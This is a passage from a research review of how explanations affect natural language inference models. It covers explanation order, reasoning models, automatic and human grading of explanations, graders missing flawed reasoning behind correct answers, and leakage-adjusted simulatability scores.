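| e-SNLI | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| ANLI, first round | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| ANLI, second round | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| ANLI, third round | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| SNLI pairs edited to change the label | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis reuses words of the premise | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| HANS, hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch | 46.3% | 30.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis copies a grammatical unit | 38.6% | 17.1% |

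The explanations helped on every test except HANS, which checks whether models rely on word overlap. T5-3B got worse on two of the three HANS patterns. A larger model, T0, improved on those two and got slightly worse on the other. T0's gains on ANLI were smaller than T5-3B's, between 5 and 7 points. The explanations made both models more robust to some shortcuts, but not consistently to word overlap.

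Kavumba and colleagues also repeated the hypothesis-only test with T0, training one model to give only labels and another to give explanations as well. Without premises, the label-only model got 63.7% of e-SNLI labels right, and the model that also explained got 33.1%, which is chance level. They concluded that having to explain stops a model from learning the cues in the hypotheses. This is a better test than the 2018 test because the same model produces both the label and the explanation.

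Another of their experiments suggests a different reading. When they trained T0 with random words in place of the explanations, its accuracy fell to 0%, even though its input included both sentences. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable labels. Training a model on text it cannot predict can evidently ruin its labels. Much of a human explanation is also unpredictable without the premise, so the 33.1% may partly reflect failed training rather than resistance to cues.

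### GPT-3 on disputed items

Jiang and colleagues compared the orders by prompting alone, using a version of GPT-3 and 259 items from LiveNLI and ChaosNLI. The prompt contained 11 worked examples. GPT-3 had to give every label that more than 20% of annotators had chosen, and its answer counted as correct only if the whole set of labels matched.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.25% |
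| Labels, then explanation | 24.7% |
| Explanation, then labels | 19.90% |
| Always giving all three labels | 14.30% |

Explaining before answering significantly lowered accuracy, while explaining afterwards made no clear difference. But all the scores are so low that they are little evidence of how explaining affects a model that can do the task. On F1, which gives partial credit, always answering with all three labels scored higher than GPT-3 did with any of the methods.

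One of the researchers graded the explanations for 35 items without knowing which order had produced them. Only about 60% were both plausible and supportive of the label. In one pair, the premise is that a Christian church replaced a temple to Jupiter, and the hypothesis is that the church had such a temple and performed rituals in Roman times. GPT-3 called this a contradiction but explained that it "may or may not have been true", which is a reason to label the pair neutral. Explanations for contradiction supported the label only 68% of the time, compared with 88% for the other labels. The order made almost no difference to how often explanations were plausible or supported the label.

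### Explanations in today's prompts

These results are now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved greatly since then. Newer evidence on NLI is limited, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that published scores on specific NLI datasets have become scarce as researchers have moved to more general reasoning tests.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, from August 2026, tested explanations as part of the prompt. The researchers gave four models six solved examples each, with or without explanations. The examples were items that the model had got wrong without help. Average accuracy on e-SNLI was as follows:

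| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 59.3% |
| No examples, but step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 59.1% |
| Six examples without explanations | 72.4% |
| Six examples with human explanations | 72.6% |
| Six examples with the model's own explanations | 71.1% |
| Six examples with explanations by GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% |
| Six examples with explanations by o3-mini | 60.8% |

The examples alone raised accuracy by 13 points. Human explanations added only 0.2 points more, far less than the variation between runs. Explanations by o3-mini removed most of the benefit of the examples, but on a test of recognising sarcasm they helped the most, raising accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4%.

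The content of the explanations did affect the models' answers. With human explanations attached to the wrong e-SNLI examples, accuracy was 10.6 points lower than with correctly matched ones. Correct explanations added almost nothing to the examples, so most of this gap came from mismatched explanations lowering accuracy. The four models date from 2024 and two are small, so newer models may behave differently.

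### Models trained to reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, because their developers have trained them to do so. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of this text on disputed items from ChaosNLI. They read off the probability that each model gave to every label, once before the chain of thought and once after it. The table gives accuracy before and after:

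| Model | MultiNLI items | SNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 68.8% → 64.4% | 66.8% → 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 66.6% → 68.9% | 61.5% → 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 73.4% → 67.2% | 68.9% → 76.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 61.4% → 60.9% | 73.8% → 77.5% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 67.0% → 64.0% | 54.5% → 75.6% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 70.5% → 61.4% | 76.6% → 77.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.7% → 67.2% | 59.6% → 77.2% |

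Reasoning helped every model on SNLI items, by an average of about 11 points. On MultiNLI items, five of the seven models got worse. The gains may be overstated, because a model trained to reason first may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once. The losses are harder to explain that way, but they may arise partly because annotators disagreed about these items, so a model can reach a defensible label that most of them did not choose.

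Even where accuracy fell, the models' probabilities usually moved slightly closer to the annotators' label distribution. To find out how much the reasoning text contributed to these changes, Chen and colleagues gave each model the chains of thought that other models had written. On MultiNLI items, the choice of text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy. The model reading the text accounted for most of the variation (83%) in how close the probabilities were to the annotators' distribution.

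The first of these figures is less impressive than it seems, because the chains often end by stating a conclusion. When the researchers kept only the first 70% of each chain, the text accounted for only 18% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 65% when they kept the first 90%. The models may largely have repeated the conclusion they were given. Intervention tests are needed to determine whether the earlier reasoning produced that conclusion.

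Models can also learn to reason better without human explanations. *Pushing the boundary on NLI* (2025) describes training models of 7 to 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. A model writes several chains of thought for each pair, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Because this method needs only labels, the researchers could train on harder datasets such as ANLI without collecting explanations. The study reports consistent gains and says that even the 7-billion-parameter model did better on adversarial NLI than earlier supervised models, though some of this advantage may come from size, since the earlier models were smaller.

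### Why the results conflict

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2022) noted in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* that studies disagreed about whether training on e-SNLI's explanations improves a model. Part of the disagreement comes from how much weight the label receives in training. Language models usually learn by averaging their errors over all the words they have to produce, so if the label is one word and the explanation is 30, the label makes up only about 3% of the average.

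Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested this on Chinese language tasks, including reading comprehension and stance detection. They trained models on explanations written by another language model. One method averaged the errors for labels and for explanations separately and then added the two averages:

L = average label loss + average explanation loss

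For a model with half a billion parameters, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3% |
| Labels and explanations, with separate averages | 77.0% |

The same explanations therefore helped or hurt depending on how training combined them with the labels. Camburu and colleagues' α serves a similar purpose, which may be why their answer-first network lost no accuracy. Kavumba and colleagues' models learned from short human explanations, which would distract less from learning the label than a long analysis does.

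The form of the explanation also matters. Stacey and colleagues trained a model on e-SNLI's highlighted words instead of its written explanations. The model divides a hypothesis into phrases and labels each one separately. If the premise is that a man in a wetsuit is walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard, only "carrying a surfboard" is neutral. The whole hypothesis is a contradiction if any phrase contradicts the premise, neutral if none does but at least one is neutral, and an entailment otherwise. The highlights show which phrase determines the label, and training on them improved the model's accuracy. Free-text explanations contain the same information, but a model trained on them must also learn to write whole sentences.

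Larger models benefit more from explaining first. Shi and colleagues found that reasoning before answering tended to hurt small models and help large ones. They suggest that a small model makes more mistakes when it analyses a whole text than when it picks out the key words. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, likewise found that only larger models could reliably explain first when answering questions about images. But the effect also varies among large models. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, where answering first mostly worked better, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5.

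The task also limits how much explaining can help. In the August 2026 study, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.6% to 80.9% but did not change accuracy on e-SNLI. A mathematics problem has intermediate results that a model can write down and use. Many SNLI labels depend on a single fact, such as whether a violin is an instrument, and a model that has already learned the fact gains little by writing it out.

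A model can reason correctly by one standard and still get the expected label wrong. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested this with 200 items where the answer was yes, no or undetermined. In one, the premise is that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, and the conclusion is that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. Classical logic accepts this because it treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Most people would reject it because the Eiffel Tower's location has nothing to do with where Socrates was born.

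A reasoning version of Qwen3 worked through the logic and answered yes. On items of this kind, reasoning models almost never gave the everyday answer, although they were nearly perfect when logic and everyday judgment agreed. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step were often closer to everyday judgment. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense moved their answers only partly towards it. Ozeki and colleagues set the everyday answers themselves, so the study does not measure how many people would agree with them. But the labels in SNLI and MultiNLI come from ordinary readers, and a model that reasons more formally than they do could be marked wrong for it.

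## Grading studies: references, raters and step-by-step marking

A program can check a label against the gold label, but an explanation has no single correct wording. Researchers have evaluated models' explanations by comparing them with human-written ones and by asking people and language models to grade them. These grades measure how good an explanation is, not whether it reports how the model reached its answer.

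### Comparing explanations with references

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a generated text also occur in reference texts written by people. It runs from 0 to 100. Using it to grade explanations assumes, as *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) describes, that an explanation is more likely to be good the more words it shares with a reference.

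Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each e-SNLI test pair, so they could compute a BLEU score for human explanations by comparing the third with the other two. The human explanations scored 22.51 and those from their answer-first network scored 22.40, although about two thirds of the network's explanations were wrong. The researchers decided that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on hand grading.

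| Writer | BLEU | Correct when graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first network | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain-first network | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Explain-first network with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| A person | 22.51 | about 90% |

The 90% figure comes from their check of the whole dataset, not of these items. BLEU ranked the three networks in the right order but put a person level with the worst of them. A network trained to predict likely words probably produces common phrasings, which overlap more with the references than a person's freer wording does. BLEU therefore cannot show how close any of the networks comes to human quality. It might help to compare similar networks, though three are too few to be sure.

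*e-ViL* (2021) ran a larger test on 3,566 generated explanations for tasks that combine text and images. The automatic score that best matched human grades correlated with them at only 0.293, where 1 would mean the same ranking. On VCR, a dataset of questions about images, BLEU had no significant correlation with human grades.

In one *e-ViL* example, word overlap with the human explanation favors the worse of two model explanations. The hypothesis is that people are flying kites at the beach, and the human explanation for the contradiction is "construction site is different from the beach". One model wrote the nonsensical "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time", which shares one word ("the") with the human explanation. Another wrote that people cannot be flying kites while standing on a street, which at least mentions a different place but shares no words with the human explanation.

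A later score, BERTScore, compares the meanings of words in context, so a synonym can count as a match. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on explanations of everyday questions. Both scores matched the votes well on grammar, but much less well on whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. People approved of many explanations with low BLEU scores, and BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree.

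### Grading by hand

Camburu and colleagues gave partial credit, which is fairer than all-or-nothing marking but makes the totals ambiguous. A score of 50% could mean that half the explanations earned full credit and the rest none, or that every explanation gave half the reasons.

Hand grading is slow, so samples are often small. The answer-first network's 34.68% is based on 80 explanations, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Some later studies also used small samples. *MorphNLI* (2025) describes a system that turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits and labels each one, so that the edits serve as the explanation. Four people graded these explanations from 0 to 2, using 20 items from each dataset. The items were drawn equally from four groups, including one where the method had corrected a wrong label and one where it had changed a right label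 to a wrong one. This is a good way to find out how the method fails, but the average grade doesn't measure how good its explanations would be on ordinary items.

Raters also need to know which qualities to grade. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) notes that earlier NLI studies had asked only whether labels and explanations were correct, and adds questions about grammar and common sense. Some qualities, such as brevity, are largely a matter of taste. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people rated 24 explanations of why a computer program had failed, and there was no explanation whose brevity they all rated the same. Raters may also favour explanations that leak the label, a problem that simulation studies examine.

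### Language models as graders

Language models can grade thousands of explanations quickly, but recent evidence suggests they grade some qualities better than others. In the study of program failures, model graders largely agreed with people on whether an explanation identified the cause and pointed to a repair, but agreed less on brevity. The models agreed with one another almost perfectly on cause and repair, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

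Legal reasoning was harder for the model graders. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) examines programs that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and extract passages as grounds for the prediction. A legal expert judged whether the passages were sufficient and whether they supported the outcome. Most model graders' agreement with the expert was only 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are uncertain because they are based on 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with one another.

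A model grader can be stricter when it is given more explanations at once. Zuo and colleagues found that models confirmed most of the labels that VariErr's annotators had validated. But when a model was given the explanations of all four models together, it approved far fewer labels and missed more of those that people had validated.

Giving the grader a human explanation to compare against can help a great deal. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied preference judgments, in which a model reads two answers to a question, writes a critique and says which answer is better. The researchers marked 49 critiques as sound or flawed, then asked three models to do the same. In a second test, the models extracted the main points from each critique and from a human critique of the same answers, and the critique passed if the two sets of points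 were similar enough.

| Grader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

GPT-4o mini alone did worse than a coin toss, which could happen if it approved almost everything and most of the critiques were flawed. Each critique is worth two percentage points, so the exact figures mean little, but all three models improved by a wide margin. Like BLEU, the method compares a text with a human reference, but it compares the points made instead of the words, so it doesn't penalise paraphrase. It still penalises a critique that makes a sound point the human did not think of.

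### Grading reconciled contradictions

Chan and colleagues used neither references nor a special grading scheme for their task of reconciling contradictory sentences, in which the explanation is the whole output. They started with 275 ChaosNLI pairs for which contradiction was the most common label, though never a unanimous one. On average, 62 of the 100 annotators had chosen it. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, labeled 195 of the pairs as contradictions, and they scored explanations only for those.

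For a premise p, a hypothesis h and an explanation e, the judge answers two ordinary NLI questions. Writing J for the label it gives, the conditions are:

Effective: J(p + e, h) = entailment

Coherent: J(p, e) ≠ contradiction

An explanation succeeds if it meets both conditions. In one pair, which also appears in VariErr, the premise is that newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. A small Qwen model wrote that preprints can cost as much as $5 because marginal costs are very low. This explanation is effective, since it repeats the hypothesis, but the judge found that it contradicted the premise. GPT-5.6 Sol met both conditions by writing that the low price was for single copies and that a bundle of about 100 could cost about $5.

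An explanation can also be coherent but fail to reconcile the two statements. In another pair, a group cooked all its food in a single clay pot, yet used several clay pots for cooking. One model explained that the pot was probably shared and that individual pots were not used for cooking, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol explained that the pot wore out and had to be replaced several times.

The two conditions together make it hard to succeed by copying. In Valentino and colleagues' check for logical validity, an explanation that merely repeated the hypothesis counted as valid. Here such an explanation fails because the judge has already found that the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

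All 13 models could answer either directly or after a chain of thought. The first three columns of figures are for explanations written after a chain of thought:

| Model | Coherent | Effective | Successful | Successful when answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 72.8% | 22.1% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 66.2% | 57.9% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 74.4% | 57.4% | 40.5% | 13.3% |
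| Qwen3.5 9B | 81.5% | 64.1% | 51.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.5% | 70.8% | 54.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 82.1% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.5% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.1% | 55.4% | 44.1% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.0% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.2% | 70.3% | 62.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.0% | 77.4% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
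| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0% | 79.5% | 62.6% | 62.1% |

Most models were better at avoiding contradictions of the premise than at making the hypothesis follow. When models reasoned first, every model's success rate rose, mainly because their explanations became more effective, though coherence fell slightly for eight of them. The three GPT-5.6 models were too close to rank, since each score has a margin of about 7 points either way.

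Chan and colleagues also found that each doubling of a model's output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and the share of annotators who had called the pair a contradiction. They suggest that models overthink. But the share of annotators is only a rough measure of how hard a pair is to reconcile, so models may instead have written more about the harder pairs.

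### How far to trust the reconciliation scores

The researchers tested the judge, Gemma, with decoy explanations designed to sound relevant without reconciling anything. In one pair, the premise is that Americans suspect Communists have infiltrated Washington, and the hypothesis is that Communists assisted the American government. The decoy was that "they" were eager to assist the government by reporting suspected Communists, where "they" has to mean the Americans. Gemma accepted only 2% of the decoys written by a model and 6% of the 50 written by people.

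The judge was less reliable on ordinary explanations. Two of the researchers graded 104 explanations and agreed on 76% of them, or 0.43 on the scale where 0 is chance agreement. The judge's agreement with each researcher was slightly lower, at 0.39 and 0.37. It gave the same verdict as the researchers on 82.3% of the 79 explanations they agreed on.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks. The precision and recall that Chan and colleagues report imply that the two people accepted 17 of the 79 explanations, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78.5%. The actual judge accepted 21, including 9 that both people had rejected. The mismatch may be partly because the people had to say whether an explanation was plausible as well as coherent, while the judge only checked for contradiction. If the same pattern holds across the full results, the success rates in the table are somewhat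 too high.

The comparison between models is more reliable. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Gemma as judge, it was stricter about coherence and usually more lenient about effectiveness, but only 2 of the 26 success rates moved outside their margins of error. It also rated Gemma's explanations slightly higher than Gemma had, so there was no sign that Gemma was biased towards its own explanations.

The scores don't measure whether an explanation is true. For example, nothing in the premise suggests that the clay pot wore out. Chan and colleagues accept this because they want to test whether models can generate possible explanations, and leave choosing the best one to a later stage. The scores were still informative enough to train on. When they rewarded Qwen3.5 2B for successful explanations, its accuracy on a set of murder mysteries rose from 38.4% to between 40.5% and 43.5%. Without this training,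 the model reached 57.2% if it reasoned before answering.

### Marking each step

A single grade for a long chain of reasoning doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A theorem prover can check individual steps, but only after someone has translated them into logic. Most research on marking steps in ordinary language concerns mathematics, where the steps are easier to separate.

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, argue that a step can be correct but useless. They also mark each step's relevance (whether it addresses the problem and helps solve it) and coherence (whether it follows from the steps before it). Mathematics teachers marked every step of 200 solutions for both qualities.

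Do and colleagues then used language models as graders. They suspected that a grader that can see how a solution ends will judge the earlier steps too leniently, so they showed it only the question and the steps up to the one it was marking. On school word problems, this raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy at judging whether steps were correct from 73.4% to 93.4%, and GPT-4o's from 90.3% to 92.7%. The gains for relevance and coherence were smaller, and GPT-4o got slightly worse at judging coherence. Some of the improvement may come from marking one step at a time rather than from hiding the later steps.

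A set of step marks still has to become a score. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, collected 150 mathematics problems and wrote a short list of the necessary steps for each. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid. The score, out of 10, is

10 × (valid steps / all steps) − length penalty − first-error penalty

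with a minimum of 0. The first-error penalty is 5 points if the first step is wrong and shrinks as the first error comes later. The length penalty depends on r, the proportion by which the number of steps differs from the reference list. For solutions longer than the reference, it is

4r × eʳ, up to a maximum of 3.

Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. Zheng and colleagues call these "lucky guesses", but that term is too strong, because a mostly valid solution can score 3 after a single slip or a single mistake by the judge. If a solution has the expected five steps and the judge rejects only the first, it gets 8 points for its valid steps and loses 5 for the early error. The length penalty can also lower the score of a thorough solution. A flawless solution with eight steps instead of five would lose 3 points.

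The judge's scores correlated with those of human graders at 0.64. Gemini's agreement with the human graders was higher when it was given only the correct final answer (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it was also given the list of necessary steps (0.44). Zheng and colleagues think the list made Gemini reject valid solutions that used different steps. EntailmentBank's marking has the same weakness because it accepts only one tree.

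### Flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer

Graders of reasoning are most useful when the answer is right, since a wrong answer already reveals an error, but this is also when they perform worst. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a step, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary fact from the question or replaced the argument with a circular one. This produced 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers. For comparison, they collected sound solutions and flawed ones with wrong answers.

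The table shows how often graders correctly distinguished sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Three of the four automatic graders mark step by step, and the fourth marks the solution as a whole.

| Graders | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four automatic graders | 79.3–89.8% | 69.5–93.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| Nine reasoning models | 90.5–96.6% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
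| 195 people | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the highest. All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. When the answer was right, people's grading accuracy fell much less than the models' did. But people graded only the easier school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse.

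Sun and colleagues argue that models solve the problem themselves and, if the answers match, miss flaws in the reasoning. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of them. These rejections were correct, but the reasoning was just as flawed before the change, so the right answer must have helped the solutions pass.

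Some of the flaws are open to dispute, however. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The "circular" solution cites invented principles, but it also notes that 20 plus its double is 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as an error because the solution never derives the 20, but checking that a number meets the conditions is a legitimate way to justify it. Whether a missing step is a fault also depends on what the reader is allowed to supply, as with the missing premises in human explanations. People did little better than chance at spotting missing steps, perhaps because many readers fill such gaps without noticing.

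Graders also miss errors outside mathematics. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of grading reasoning on programming tasks, including Do and colleagues' method. The methods misjudged 1,069 cases, approving flawed reasoning in 709 and rejecting sound reasoning in 360. If each method graded all 732 items, the methods were wrong about half the time on average and missed more than 60% of the flawed reasoning.

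Two of the causes that Li and colleagues identified would also matter in NLI. One is how a method combines its step marks. Averaging them can hide a fatal error among many valid steps, while taking the lowest can fail a sound argument because of one misjudged step. The other is ambiguity, since the graders tended to accept reasoning that confidently assumed one reading of a task that allowed more than one.

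### Whether NLI resembles mathematics

How much these failures matter depends on how often right answers come with bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that this almost never happened in mathematics. In preference judgments, however, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a smaller model's. The researchers attribute the difference to guessing, because a mathematics problem has many possible answers and a model is unlikely to hit the right one by accident, whereas a choice between two answers is easy to guess.

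With three labels, NLI looks much more like the second case. Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of answers matters. Let s be the share of items on which a model reasons soundly, and assume that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Let g be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is unsound. The share of right answers that rest on unsound reasoning is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

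For a model that reasons soundly half the time, this gives:

| Situation | g | Right answers with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing one of 1,000 numbers | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Guessing one of three labels | 0.33 | 25% |
| Guessing one of two options | 0.50 | 33% |
| Using the cues in SNLI's hypotheses | 0.67 | 40% |

The last row uses the accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier. If models could only guess blindly, NLI would be slightly safer than a two-option choice, but cues in the hypotheses make it less safe.

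Unsound reasoning is not always a guess, though, because a solution can contain a local slip and recover from it. Do and colleagues examined flawed solutions to school problems and found that 52% still reached the right answer when every step was relevant and coherent, compared with 24% otherwise. So g can be high in mathematics too, and the low rate that Wang and colleagues found may be due as much to the models' skill as to the number of possible answers. That rate may also be too low, because they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such a grader will overlook flaws when the answer is right. In this case, however, the grader had a correct solution to compare against.

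If skill matters this much, strong models should also have fewer badly supported right answers in NLI. With s at 0.9 and g still at 0.67, the share falls to about 7%. There is little direct evidence, and it is old. In 2020, graders rejected about 9% of NILE's explanations for correctly labelled pairs, but those explanations did not necessarily show how the system chose its labels.

Disputed NLI pairs are also like preference judgments in that both allow several good reasons for the same choice. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, even if its point was true but minor. Some of the 26% to 44% they counted as flawed may therefore reflect different priorities. An NLI grader with one reference explanation would face the same problem with the pair about being sick of winter, where two annotators chose contradiction for different reasons.

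Wang and colleagues gave no credit for the reasoning when the choice was wrong, because they found that a wrong choice almost always came with a flawed critique. In NLI this rule would discard good explanations, since LiveNLI's annotators often gave legitimate reasons for labels that differed from the original one.

Many NLI items also have few reasoning steps to grade. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish questions that require a search through intermediate steps from those that a learned association can answer. Their example of the second kind is a CommonsenseQA item in which someone who wants to be where the people are goes to "populated areas". Inferring that a woman playing a violin is playing an instrument is closer to this kind. The explanation is a single fact, and a model can state it correctly whether or not it used that fact to choose the label.

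## Simulation studies: whether explanations help predict a model

Simulation studies test whether an explanation is related to how a model chose its label, which grading the explanation cannot show. If an explanation conveys how a model decides, an observer who reads it should predict the model's answers better than one who does not.

A program might label every pair with "sleeping" in the hypothesis a contradiction. A faithful explanation would state this rule, so an observer could predict the program's answer to the next such pair, even if the right label is entailment. A plausible explanation, such as that nobody inspects a uniform while asleep, would lead the observer to expect the right label and fail to predict the error.

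Researchers use the term simulatability for how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines it as the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Early studies used people as observers, but most recent ones use a language model, which can make these predictions for thousands of items.

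### When the explanation gives away the answer

An observer can predict a model's answer without learning anything about the model. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe two ways this happens. The input may be so easy that the observer guesses the answer from it, or the explanation may state the answer. The second is the label leakage that Kumar and Talukdar tried to avoid. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the observer can name the model's answer from the explanation alone.

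Most human explanations leak the label. The observer in their study, a version of Google's T5, could predict the label from the explanation alone for about 97% of the explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E. Camburu and colleagues had treated it as a success when their label network did about as well from human explanations alone.

Leakage makes explanations harder to evaluate, though Hase and colleagues do not consider it a fault, since a good reason for a label usually makes the label obvious. On SNLI, an observer given both the input and the explanation predicted at least 93% of the answers for every system in their main tests, including one whose explanations were actively misleading.

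### Adjusting for leakage

Their remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), starts from three predictions for each item. The observer predicts the model's answer from the input x and the explanation e together, from x alone, and from e alone. Let C be 1 if a prediction matches the model's answer and 0 if it does not. The gain from the explanation is

g = C(x, e) − C(x)

which is 1 if the explanation corrected the observer, −1 if it misled the observer, and 0 if it made no difference. Subtracting C(x) removes the credit for answers that the observer could guess anyway.

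To deal with leakage, they sort the items by C(e). Items with C(e) = 1 are leaking and the others are non-leaking. They average g within each group and then average the two results:

LAS = ½ × (average gain, leaking items + average gain, non-leaking items)

The groups count equally, however different their sizes, so that the many leaking items do not swamp the few others.

An invented example with ten pairs shows the effect. The observer can tell the label from the explanation alone for eight of them.

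| | Leaking (8 pairs) | Non-leaking (2 pairs) | All 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the explanation | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Right with the explanation | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Gain | +25 points | −50 points | +10 points |

The plain gain is 10 points, so the explanations seem to help a little. LAS is ½ × (25 − 50) = −12.5, because one of the two explanations that did not reveal the answer misled the observer.

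The score can also depend heavily on a few non-leaking pairs. In the example, one such pair moved it by 25 points. With 97% leakage, about 300 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 test pairs would determine half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that when leakage is this common, averaging the two groups may not correct for it.

The other weakness is that leakage still affects the leaking group. For the two pairs that the observer got right only with the explanation, the explanation may have helped just by stating the label. *RORA* (2024) criticizes LAS on similar grounds, along with several related scores, including *REV* (2022), which measures how much an explanation reduces the observer's uncertainty. *RORA*'s method finds the words that give the label away, then uses edited versions of the explanations to train an observer that does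 not depend on those words.

### What the adjusted scores showed

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four T5 systems. The table gives their SNLI results, with 95% margins of error for LAS. For human explanations, the answer to predict is the human label.

| Source of the explanations | LAS | Observer's accuracy with input and explanation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | – |
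| Explains every label, then chooses one | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 20.94 |
| One network that answers, then explains its answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | 19.41 |
| Explains first, then answers | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 19.96 |
| One network that explains without seeing its own answer | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | 19.54 |

The top system has the same basic design as NILE. It scored higher than the human score, but the margins of error overlap too much to rank the two. The bottom system did badly because its non-leaking explanations misled the observer. It generated them without using the label it had predicted, so some presumably supported a different label.

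A good LAS score does not show that the stated reasons produced the answer. The network that answers first scored about as well as people, although it wrote each explanation after choosing the label. LAS rewards explanations that fit the model's answers, and a rationalisation can fit them too.

Neither BLEU, the word-overlap score, nor human ratings correlated with LAS, and BLEU was almost the same for all four systems. Crowd workers rated explanations for 200 items from each dataset on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of their ratings was whether the explanation leaked the answer. On SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. The difference is small, but it suggests that people give an explanation some credit just for making the label plain.

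Three of the researchers also acted as the observer for 600 items. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the gains for individual items correlated less well (0.29). The researchers could tell the answer from the explanation in 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking. The small non-leaking group, which determines half of a LAS score, therefore contains many explanations that leak the answer to a human reader.

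### Predicting the answer to a related question

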